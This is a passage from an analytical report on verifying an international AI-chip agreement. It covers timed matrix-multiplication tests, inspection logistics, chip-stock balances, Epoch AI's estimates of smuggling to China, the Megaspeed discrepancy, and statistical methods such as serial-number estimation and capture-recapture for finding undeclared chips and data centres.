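A timed computation shows whether the chip is as fast as the host declared, and it works even on older chips that have no usable key. For example, the inspector could have the chip multiply 1,000 pairs of 40,000 by 40,000 matrices filled with random 8-bit integers. Each multiplication takes about 1.28 × 10^14 operations. An H100 working at 70 percent of its rated speed would finish all 1,000 in about a minute and a half. The A100, Nvidia's previous model, would need almost three and a half minutes even at its full rated speed.

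The inspector doesn't need an H100 to check the answers. To test whether C is really the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random vector r (a single column of numbers) and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about 13,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication itself, so a laptop can do it in seconds. If each entry of r is picked at random from a million possible values, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised it in the 1970s.

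Sending all 1,000 products to the laptop would take too long, so the chip sends only a commitment to each one. The inspector then picks ten and asks for them in full. An A100 would have to skip more than half the multiplications to finish on time, and it would then pass all ten checks less than once in 2,000 tries.

The time is only evidence of a minimum speed, because a fast chip can be made to run slowly. So the test can't detect a host that declares new chips as old ones. To catch this, the inspector needs the signed reply or has to look inside the package.

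An X-ray image shows how many dies and memory stacks a package contains and how they are arranged, which is enough to distinguish one generation from another. It does not show the smallest circuits, so a die with a few altered ones would look normal. Dismantling can reveal such alterations, but it destroys the chip and needs a specialised laboratory. Neither method shows whether a chip works, so a host with thousands of burnt-out H100s could remove working ones and put the dead ones in their slots without either method detecting the swap. Inspectors could give every selected chip the signed challenge and the timed computation, but X-ray only perhaps 20 of them and dismantle only two or three.

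Starting a server, isolating it and running the electronic tests might take half an hour. The 300 chips will be in almost as many servers, so the work comes to about 150 hours, or roughly four working days for five teams.

### One chip at two sites

A host can also pass an inspection with genuine chips if it shows the same ones twice. Suppose the state has declared 100,000 chips at ten sites, but 1,000 are missing. Inspectors visit one site a week and announce each visit a few days ahead. The host fills the empty slots at the next site with chips from a site the inspectors have already seen. A thousand chips fit into 125 servers, which weigh about 16 tonnes in total and would fit on one or two trucks.

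Unique identities make double showing much harder, because a chip shown at one site on Monday can't sign for a different chip on another site's list on Thursday. But if the host fixes each site's list only on the day of the visit, it can report that chips have moved between visits and validly list the same chips at both sites. Fixing a single list for all ten sites on one day prevents this.

In the Supermicro case, the dummies allegedly appeared at two inspections, one by auditors in August and one by the Commerce Department in December. If the auditors had put a hard-to-remove mark on each dummy and recorded its serial number with the mark, a Commerce Department inspector with access to those records could have spotted any dummy whose number had changed.

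Inspecting all ten sites at once prevents double showing even when inspectors can only count chips, but it takes ten full teams. With four teams and no warning to the host, inspectors have a 40 percent chance of being at the site with the empty slots. With enough warning, the host can fill every slot at those four sites and leave the empty ones at one of the other six.

Stopping the movement of hardware at every site achieves nearly the same result with fewer people. One or two inspectors go to each site on the first morning and seal the loading doors and any other exits large enough for a server. The testing teams can then visit the sites one after another. People still have to come and go, and a technician could carry out a single module in a bag, so the inspectors at the doors also have to search bags.

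Cameras at the exits can record movement between inspections. A large site regularly sends out failed chips, so a box leaving is not suspicious in itself, and the inspector has to compare each one with the transfers in the registry. The host could also feed old footage to a camera's recorder. To prevent this, the camera can sign each image with a secret key, and a screen in its field of view can display random numbers that the inspector sends during the day.

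Short-notice inspections work if the notice is shorter than the time the host needs to move the chips. If two sites are 400 kilometres apart, and ten pairs of technicians each need 20 minutes to remove or install a server, the host needs about 13 hours to move 125 servers. Removal takes about four hours, the drive five and reinstallation another four. Six hours' notice would be too short for the host to complete the move, but two days' notice would be long enough. If the sites are in the same city, the host needs about nine hours. If inspectors must first apply for visas, the host has weeks, so a treaty would have to require that visas be issued in advance or that inspectors be stationed in the country.

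### Trade secrets, security and downtime

Hosts have good reasons to object to such visits. The servers may hold a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, customers' private data or military software. An inspector who connects a device to them could steal these or plant something. Hosts also lose income if an inspection interrupts the data centre's operation.

Arms control inspections usually protect the host's secrets through managed access, in which the host may hide whatever the inspector doesn't need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to randomly selected parts of a building, but it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. In a data centre, the host could hang curtains over the network cabling and lead the inspector to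 the selected racks by a fixed route, but it must not influence which racks are selected. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of managing access, among other things. Managed access in arms control differs mainly in that the two sides agree on the rules beforehand and the items are selected at random.

Removing the server's drives prevents most of the risk of data theft. A chip's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the host can shut the server down, take out the drives and let the inspector start the server from a clean drive. The inspector can run every test in the table without the host's software or data.

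Checking the chips is harder if the inspector also wants to know what they have been doing, because the stored logs in Shavit's design include copies of part of the model. Shavit's solution has the host hand over only fingerprints of these copies and of the matching training records. The two sides then jointly check the copies against the records, without the inspector receiving the originals.

The inspector's own equipment is a security risk to the host. One precaution is to have the inspector bring ten identical test devices. The host randomly picks one for the inspection and takes several others apart to look for hidden functions. The device used on the servers stays in the country, and the inspector leaves with only the signed results.

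Taking servers offline for checks loses little computing time. If 300 servers are each offline for two hours, the host loses 4,800 chip-hours, which the whole stock provides in about three minutes. Interrupting a training run that uses all the chips together loses more. If each restart takes ten minutes, removing 300 servers one at a time would delay the run by 50 hours. Announcing the selected chips in six batches of 50 would cut the delay to one hour, and this is safe because movement of chips has already stopped. Operators also keep spare servers to cover ordinary failures.

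A host that won't admit inspectors to the data hall could send the selected chips to a neutral site, perhaps a laboratory in a third country. The chips arrive without storage, and the inspector can use X-ray machines that would be awkward to take into a data centre. But 300 H100s are worth about $9 million, and the host would be without them for a week or more. An inspector who doesn't see a chip leave its slot also learns only that the host had it somewhere. To prove where it was installed, someone both sides trust has to watch the technician remove the chip and seal it in a container.

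### What the proposals leave untested

Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent for random inspection. Under those treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Missile inspectors didn't have to examine software, but Shavit's system relies on evidence in a chip's logs, which must be protected against a government's hackers. Shavit presents the system as a high-level design with open problems. For older chips that can't run the logging firmware, inspectors would have to rely on counting and testing, which shows that the chips are there but not what the host has used them for.

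Baker's cost estimate depends on inspections that don't expose the data on the chips. Removing the drives may be enough to protect that data during tests of identity and speed. A military host might still refuse, because even the number and type of chips in a hall can be secret.

Inspectors could watch for chip movement all year under the permanent monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, instead of starting with each visit. Challenge inspections at suspect sites would be harder. The host hasn't declared any chips there, so inspectors would have no list to sample from and would have to search the building.

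Governments could try out much of this before they sign an agreement. A friendly operator could let one team hide fakes among its chips as well as it can, while a second team looks for them. The trial would need to be fairly large, because even if the inspectors tested 30 fakes and recognised every one, the result would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a test that misses nearly one fake in ten.

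## Estimating missing chips from production and trade records

An inspector can only sample chips that appear on a list. A host can leave a chip off its own list, but it can't as easily keep the chip out of the records of the factory that made it, the firm that shipped it and the customs office that probably logged it. The inspector can add up such records to estimate how many chips the host should have, then compare that estimate with the number inspectors have located.

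### The balance and its errors

The comparison is ordinary bookkeeping:

unaccounted stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − chips destroyed − located stock

Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium and call the result "material unaccounted for". Suppose a state starts the year with 2 million chips:

| Entry | Chips | Margin of error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
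| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Production | + 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Imports | + 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Exports | − 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Failed or retired | − 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Located by inspectors | − 2,570,000 | 5,000 |
| Unaccounted | 30,000 | about 25,000 |

The state reports that 5 percent of its opening stock failed or went out of service, but the inspectors know only that the true figure is between 4 and 6 percent. One percentage point of 2 million chips is 20,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the inspector adds their squares and takes the root. In thousands of chips:

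√(10² + 3² + 10² + 2² + 20² + 5²) ≈ 25

Because the calculation squares the errors before adding them, the largest one accounts for most of the margin. If the inspectors eliminated every error except the one in failures and retirements, the margin would still be 20,000 chips. That many H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

Suppose the inspector raises an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds the margin of 25,000 chips. An honest host then triggers a false alarm about 2.5 percent of the time. A host that hides 50,000 chips triggers the alarm 97 percent of the time, and one that hides 20,000 does so about 34 percent of the time. A host that hides 1,000, the smallest diversion that matters under the draft treaty, triggers it 3 percent of the time. A balance can therefore expose a large diversion but is nearly useless for detecting one that small.

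Errors also build up over the years. If the yearly errors in the failure rate were independent, they would combine to give a margin of about 45,000 chips after five years. But a host that overstates failures will do so every year, and unless inspectors watch dead chips being destroyed, after five years it will have 100,000 working chips recorded as scrap.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give a rough account of who holds the world's AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips (probably measured in H100-equivalents), they count 15.7 million as traced to a company. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this figure as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

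The million is an uncertain bound because it rests on a judgement about what further tracing could achieve. The ownership figures, which Epoch AI derives mainly from sales, also don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled to China, so a smuggled chip presumably still counts as its first buyer's property.

### From wafer to sale

A factory called a fab makes the dies on a wafer, a silicon disc that yields dozens of them. A packaging plant adds the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a server maker installs the finished packages, and a distributor often sells the servers. Each stage leaves different records:

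| Stage | Who does it | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC of Taiwan has about 90 percent of advanced capacity | Wafers started, finished and scrapped |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | HBM stacks sent to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | Finished packages of each model |
| Servers | Several firms, including Supermicro and Gigabyte | Serial numbers and first buyers |
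| Sales | Many distributors and cloud companies | Invoices, customs entries and delivery addresses |

Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count chips, because most of what leaves an advanced packaging line is an AI chip and a registry would list each package. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the packaging share at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded.

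Wafers are too early a production stage for a precise count of AI chips. The four designers used around 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that fabs made in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. A 10 percent error in the total would be nearly as large as the designers' whole share. If a wafer yields 40 working dies, a host needs only 25 wafers for 1,000 single-die chips.

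Outsiders can't count TSMC's wafers directly, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing TSMC's revenue from each type of wafer by an estimated price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its most advanced wafers, which implies about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Prices between $17,000 and $22,000 give a range of 364,000 to 471,000. Epoch AI's figures for the four quarters of 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm.

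Inspectors in a fab could count the chips instead of relying on these guesses. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes on-site inspections to check that a fab makes no more than an agreed number of chips, or only authorised designs. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring memory, logic dies and all later steps up to server assembly, along with key machinery such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines.

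The inspector could then compare each stage's output with the next stage's input. A plant that received 500,000 HBM stacks and puts five in each package should have made 100,000 packages, minus any it can show were scrapped or are still in progress. To hide chips from this comparison, a manufacturer would have to falsify records consistently across several companies in several countries.

The inspector has to count the goods at every stage on the same day, because production takes months. Packaging begins roughly eight weeks before a sale, and the fab finishes the wafers even earlier. Finished chips can also wait for a buyer. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. An analyst who subtracted sales from production would have counted these chips as missing, even though Nvidia still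 had them.

Records become less reliable after the sale. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre processors through intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware notes, so its own records often don't show who ends up using them. Governments may know even less. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to tell him who its Malaysian buyers were, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

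Sometimes the buyer's records reveal missing chips. Chinese tax invoices showed that Sharetronic had obtained about 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. A treaty could give inspectors access to tax, loan and insurance records, which companies have their own reasons to keep accurate.

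Scher and Thiergart argue for focusing more on chips and their supply chain than on searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find and developers are learning to train one model across many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that tracking chips from owner to owner could still work if developers split their computing among small clusters.

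### A state that makes its own chips

If a state imports all its chips, foreign sellers can supply much of the data for the estimate, but if it makes its own, the production figure is part of its own declaration. China increasingly makes its own. Epoch AI found that after official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

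Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The more likely problem is undeclared output from a declared fab, and the easiest figure to falsify is the yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a fab processes 50,000 wafers a year with 60 dies on each, or 3 million dies. If the host declares a yield of 35 percent but the true yield is 40 percent, it has 150,000 undeclared working dies, enough for 75,000 chips with two dies each. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers would still miss these dies, because a yield of 35 percent would be believable.

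A host could hide working chips by declaring a lower yield than its fab achieved. To catch this, inspectors can require the fab to keep its rejected dies. Suppose the fab made 3 million dies and the host declared a yield of 35 percent when the true yield was 40 percent. The fab should have 1.95 million rejects but would have only 1.8 million, because 150,000 working dies were not declared. The host could make up the difference with fake dies, so the inspectors would test a random sample of the rejects before watching the fab crush the rest.

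Memory provides a separate check. If each chip needs eight HBM stacks, the 75,000 hidden chips need 600,000 stacks that the host must have made, imported or stockpiled. Stockpiles can be very large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, around the time new American controls blocked such sales. That is enough for about 875,000 chips at eight stacks each. The opening balance therefore has to include components, since a host with no undeclared chips on the day of the count could later assemble some from stockpiled parts.

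Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. If monitoring production proved infeasible, they would consider banning all new AI chips. A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down.

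### The Megaspeed discrepancy

The best-known mismatch between chip imports and inventory is at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg, but only about 86,000 were catalogued, a gap of about 50,000.

Such a gap can have innocent causes. Some processors may have been in transit or in warehouses when Nvidia compiled its catalogue. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, so a server that went first to Malaysia and then to Indonesia could have been counted twice. Converting rack counts into processor counts can also introduce errors. Megaspeed might also have lawfully resold some hardware. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Malaysia has required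 a permit to re-export such chips only since July 2025, so earlier sales abroad may have left no permit.

One explanation is that someone illegally sent the processors to China. Singaporean authorities suspect that servers declared for delivery to Malaysia went elsewhere, according to The Korea Times, and Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported chips illegally. The US Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation, but the official statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* announces no charges against the company. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

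Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The newspaper asked the ministry which sites it had visited and what it had found, but had received no answer by publication. Even if inspectors found all 86,000 processors where they belong, that would not be evidence about the other 50,000.

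Bloomberg later identified a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai at a data-centre project linked to a former Megaspeed executive. A Chinese company had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan, and the reporters used a public warranty database to trace its serial number to the manufacturer, Gigabyte (Freedom Bunker, *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips*, 2026). Gigabyte said it had delivered the rack legally to an unnamed Malaysian customer in late 2025. This is strong evidence that one rack reached China, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted it. Even if the rack came from Megaspeed, it would account for less than 0.2 percent of the gap.

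Other documents are harder to fit into a balance. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware contracts. But the records include deposits, loans and data-centre agreements, so an inspector can't enter the total as imports, and they don't show hardware reaching China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* cites shipping records that do show deliveries. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware from October 2025 to February 2026, months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal block list.

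With serial numbers for all 136,000 imports, an inspector could quickly check whether the gap is real. If 50,000 processors are missing, a random sample of seven has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 would give an estimate of the number missing to within about 7,400. The company could then account for each missing processor with a resale contract, a repair record or the processor itself.

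### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling to China

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. It had no registry to check, so it used two methods, one based on reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the market for smuggled chips inside China.

The first approach starts with a database of 12 alleged or proven cases, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for almost 90 percent of the total computing power.

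Epoch AI then allows for allegations that are false or overstated, and for chips that never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 processors. It applies a further discount by assuming that reporting is about 80 percent accurate overall, with a 90 percent range of 61 to 94 percent. It also corrects some cases individually. Hao Global, for example, initially agreed to buy over 7,000 processors, according to The Wire China, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that a plea deal indicates reached China.

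Next, Epoch AI divides by the share of smuggling that has been discovered. It estimates that share at 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a note to the same article gives 10 to 60 percent). The central estimate draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments.

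With rough midpoints, in thousands of H100-equivalents, the calculation is

(0.75 × 141 + 0.5 × 111 + 30) × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610

where the 30 stands for the ten smaller cases. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, regardless of how the chips got there. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives about 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI widens both ranges for parts of 2025, partly because a single seller reportedly moved almost $400 million of hardware within a few months. It also assumes that only about 82 percent of chips pass through sellers whom journalists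 could find, since some buyers arrange their own smuggling. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Finally, Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the case-based model. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of this interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about nine times for the case-based model and ten for the resale model. Averaging narrows an interval this much only if the two models' errors are largely independent. The errors are probably not entirely independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and both models rely on much of the same journalism, so the published interval may be too narrow.

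### Why the range is so wide

The detection rate causes most of the uncertainty in the case-based model. After the discounts, the known cases come to about 153,000 H100-equivalents in the rough calculation. If 80 percent of smuggling has been detected, the total is about 190,000. If only 10 percent has, it is 1.5 million, eight times as much. The range assumed for reporting accuracy changes the total by a factor of only 1.5.

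Finding more smuggling cases doesn't necessarily improve the estimate, because a new case could mean either that investigators are now catching most smugglers or that there are far more smugglers than anyone thought. The estimate also depends heavily on a few large discoveries. Without the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, it would be about 96,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of the total with them.

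The detection rate also depends on who searches and where they look. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million from 2023 to 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips, or roughly 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

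Two earlier estimates are of a similar size. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, used their figure as a starting point for projecting 2025. Epoch AI compares the three, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
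|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence that they are correct, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 percent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips.

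### What a registry would change

A registry would let inspectors measure the missing share directly instead of borrowing a detection rate from tax evasion to estimate smuggling. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of roughly 22 million. Suppose a registry listed the whole stock, treated here for simplicity as 22 million equal chips, and 3 percent were no longer where their owners said they were. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly include a missing chip. With about 4,500 checks, inspectors could estimate the missing share to within half a percentage point, which would put the number of missing chips between 550,000 and 770,000.

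The inspectors would also know who last held each missing chip. The Shanghai rack came to light because a borrower pledged it to a bank and reporters looked up the serial number. With a registry, a routine check on the Malaysian customer could have shown that the rack was gone, even if no document in Shanghai had mentioned it.

The sample would show that chips were missing but not where they had gone. It would also depend on inspectors having access to the registered addresses in every country, and on the registry being complete. The opening stock in the balance would still depend on estimates like Epoch AI's unless old factory and sales records covered the chips smuggled before the registry began. Inspectors might then have to look for undeclared sites using power data, satellite images and tips, and use the overlap between these sources to estimate how many sites they had missed.

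## Estimating undeclared chips from partial sightings

Trade records can show roughly how many chips a host should have, but the margin of error is far larger than the thousand H100s that matter under the draft treaty. Scattered sightings of chips and data centres provide separate evidence. An inspector can estimate a total without a complete list by using serial numbers, the overlap between two incomplete lists, or the results of a random search.

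### Serial numbers

Suppose a state's only chipmaker numbers its packages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the state declares an output of 250,000. Customs officers and repair shops abroad record the numbers on 20 of the chips, and the highest is 285,000. If the numbering has no gaps, the declaration is false, because the chipmaker must have made at least 285,000. The true total is probably a little higher, since a sample of 20 will rarely include the last chip made. The usual estimate is

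N = m + m/k − 1

where m is the highest of the k numbers seen. The numbers in the sample divide the range up to m into k gaps, and the gap above the highest number should on average be as long as the others. Here the estimate is 285,000 + 14,250 − 1 = 299,249. If the total were N, the chance that all 20 numbers would be 285,000 or lower is about (285,000/N)^20. This falls below 5 percent when N exceeds 331,000, which is therefore the 95 percent upper limit.

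This method can count chips that nobody outside the host has seen, such as those in a secret warehouse, as long as their serial numbers belong to the same series as those of the visible chips.

Starting in 1943, American analysts in London used serial numbers to estimate German arms production. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared these estimates with the German armaments ministry's records. For tanks, the analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers from captured vehicles, log books and repair records.

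| Tanks made per month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Earlier intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The first serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high, and the other two were 10 and 4 percent too low. The intelligence agencies' estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times the true figures.

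The formula alone would not have produced these results, because the chassis numbers had gaps. Tank makers started a new block of 100 numbers for each new model and often left the previous block unfinished. The analysts noticed that 42 percent of the Mark II numbers in their sample fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the highest. If the lowest quarter was always full, an average block contained about 25/0.42 ≈ 60 tanks, and an analyst who assumed full blocks would have overestimated output by two thirds.

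Gearboxes had simpler, unbroken numbering, so the analysts could estimate production from far fewer tanks. They had only two Panther tanks to examine. They used the mould numbers on the wheels' rubber tyres to estimate how many moulds the factories had, and asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could make. This gave an estimate of 270 tanks a month for February 1944, and the records showed 276.

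Ruggles and Brodie also report failures that could recur with chips:

- **A separate series.** The analysts put V-2 rocket production up to mid-September 1944 at no fewer than 670, but the true figure was 1,900. The Germans had numbered the early experimental rockets separately and fired none of them at England or Belgium.
- **Parts without a finished product.** The analysts used component numbers to estimate that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. It probably made no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up assembly.
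- **A neglected type.** The estimate for assault guns in 1942 was 71 percent too low, because the teams in the field rarely recorded their markings.

The estimate will be too high if the chipmaker skips serial numbers or gives them to chips that later fail testing, and too low if it restarts numbering at 1 for each batch. Random numbers make the formula useless. If the chipmaker picks a random 12-digit number for each of its 300,000 chips, 20 sightings will give an estimate of about a trillion.

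The German manufacturers had numbered their equipment mainly to trace faults and manage spare parts. A host under a treaty would know that inspectors were reading its serial numbers. The treaty could require consecutive numbering, but the host could still mark its secret chips with a second series and keep them away from outsiders. The inspector would then have to find one of those chips, which would prove a violation just as an untagged missile would.

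### Two overlapping lists

Inspectors can also compare two independent searches for data centres. Suppose satellite analysts find 400 sites in a country and electricity records reveal 300, with 240 sites on both lists. The satellites found 240 of the 300 sites in the electricity records, or 80 percent. If they also found 80 percent of all the sites in the country, the total is 400/0.8 = 500. In general,

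N = (sites on list A × sites on list B) / sites on both = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different sites, so about 40 of the estimated 500 are missing from both. Random variation gives the estimated total a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 sites. Biologists call the method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

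The estimate is only reliable if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Large data centres violate this assumption, because they have both conspicuous cooling equipment and conspicuous electricity bills. Suppose the country really has 720 sites of two kinds:

| Sites | True number | Found by satellite | Found in electricity records | Found in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
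| Conspicuous | 320 | 300 | 240 | 225 |
| Inconspicuous | 400 | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| All | 720 | 400 | 300 | 240 |

The bottom row has the same search results as before, so the formula still gives 500. But 260 sites are missing from both lists instead of 40, and nearly all of them are inconspicuous. The satellites found 80 percent of the sites in the electricity records only because most of those sites were easy to find.

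The inspector can correct this by applying the formula to each kind of site separately. This gives estimates of 320 conspicuous sites (300 × 240 / 225) and 400 inconspicuous ones (100 × 60 / 15). The correction requires knowing which features make a site hard to find. The second estimate is much less certain than the first, since it depends on an overlap of only 15 sites.

Separating the sites doesn't help with sites that neither source could detect. If the host builds 50 underground data centres with their own power supply, the numbers in the table don't change, so the estimate stays at 500, or 720 with the correction.

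A host can also inflate the estimate to discredit it. If it builds 60 empty halls with fake cooling units, the satellite list grows to 460 and the estimate rises from 500 to 575. Inspectors can also inflate the estimate by failing to match entries for the same site. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, while an electricity company might list each building's meter. If inspectors miss 40 of the 240 matches because of such differences, the estimate rises from 500 to 600.

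Existing lists of data centres are far from complete, even where nobody is trying to hide them. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 403 very large US data centres and checked it against satellite images. They estimate that these sites account for 56 to 82 percent of the electricity that such data centres use in the US. The range reflects uncertainty about how heavily operators use their sites, and the national total is also an estimate.

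Smaller sites are harder still to list. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to significant computing power. An inspector couldn't safely estimate how many sites are missing by applying capture-recapture to two public lists, because both probably rely on the same permits and press reports.

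### Random search

Inspectors can search at random even without any list of sites. Fetter and Garwin consider a host that illegally places 100 untagged missiles in an area where it may deploy tagged ones. Inspectors search a random 1 percent of the area four times a year, and have a 20 percent chance of spotting each missile that is there. The chance of finding any particular missile in one inspection is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Over eight inspections, the chance of missing all 100 is

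(1 − 0.002)^(100 × 8) ≈ 0.20

so the inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding at least one within two years. The number of permitted missiles makes no difference.

The result depends on the missiles being scattered. If the host parks all 100 together, each inspection has only a 1 percent chance of covering the right place, and the chance of finding any within two years falls to about 8 percent. A military commander might avoid grouping missiles this way because one strike could destroy the whole force. But a host hiding chips has an incentive to keep them together, because that makes it easier to train a model.

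The size of a search for data centres is better measured by the number of places that could house the chips than by land area, because most land has no building with enough electricity. A thousand H100s need only about 32 racks and a little over 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from an earlier survey that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least 1 MW. A hidden data centre could also be in a factory or a warehouse.

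Suppose a country has 30,000 buildings with a suitable electricity supply, and one of them contains 1,000 hidden H100s. Inspectors visit a random 1 percent, or 300 buildings, four times a year, and have a 90 percent chance of recognising the chips if they enter the right building. Their chance of success within two years is only

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)^8 ≈ 7 percent

Splitting the chips among ten buildings gives inspectors ten targets but also many more places to search. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that there are millions of commercial electricity customers of that size. If there are 2 million candidate buildings and inspectors make as many visits as before, their chance of finding at least one of the ten sites is about 1 percent.

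Inspectors can improve these odds by first narrowing the list. Suppose satellite images and electricity records let them exclude 95 percent of the 30,000 buildings, with an 80 percent chance that the hidden site remains on the list. The 2,400 visits are then enough to check all 1,500 remaining buildings, and the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent. This is ten times the chance without the filter, provided the filter does keep 80 percent of hidden sites.

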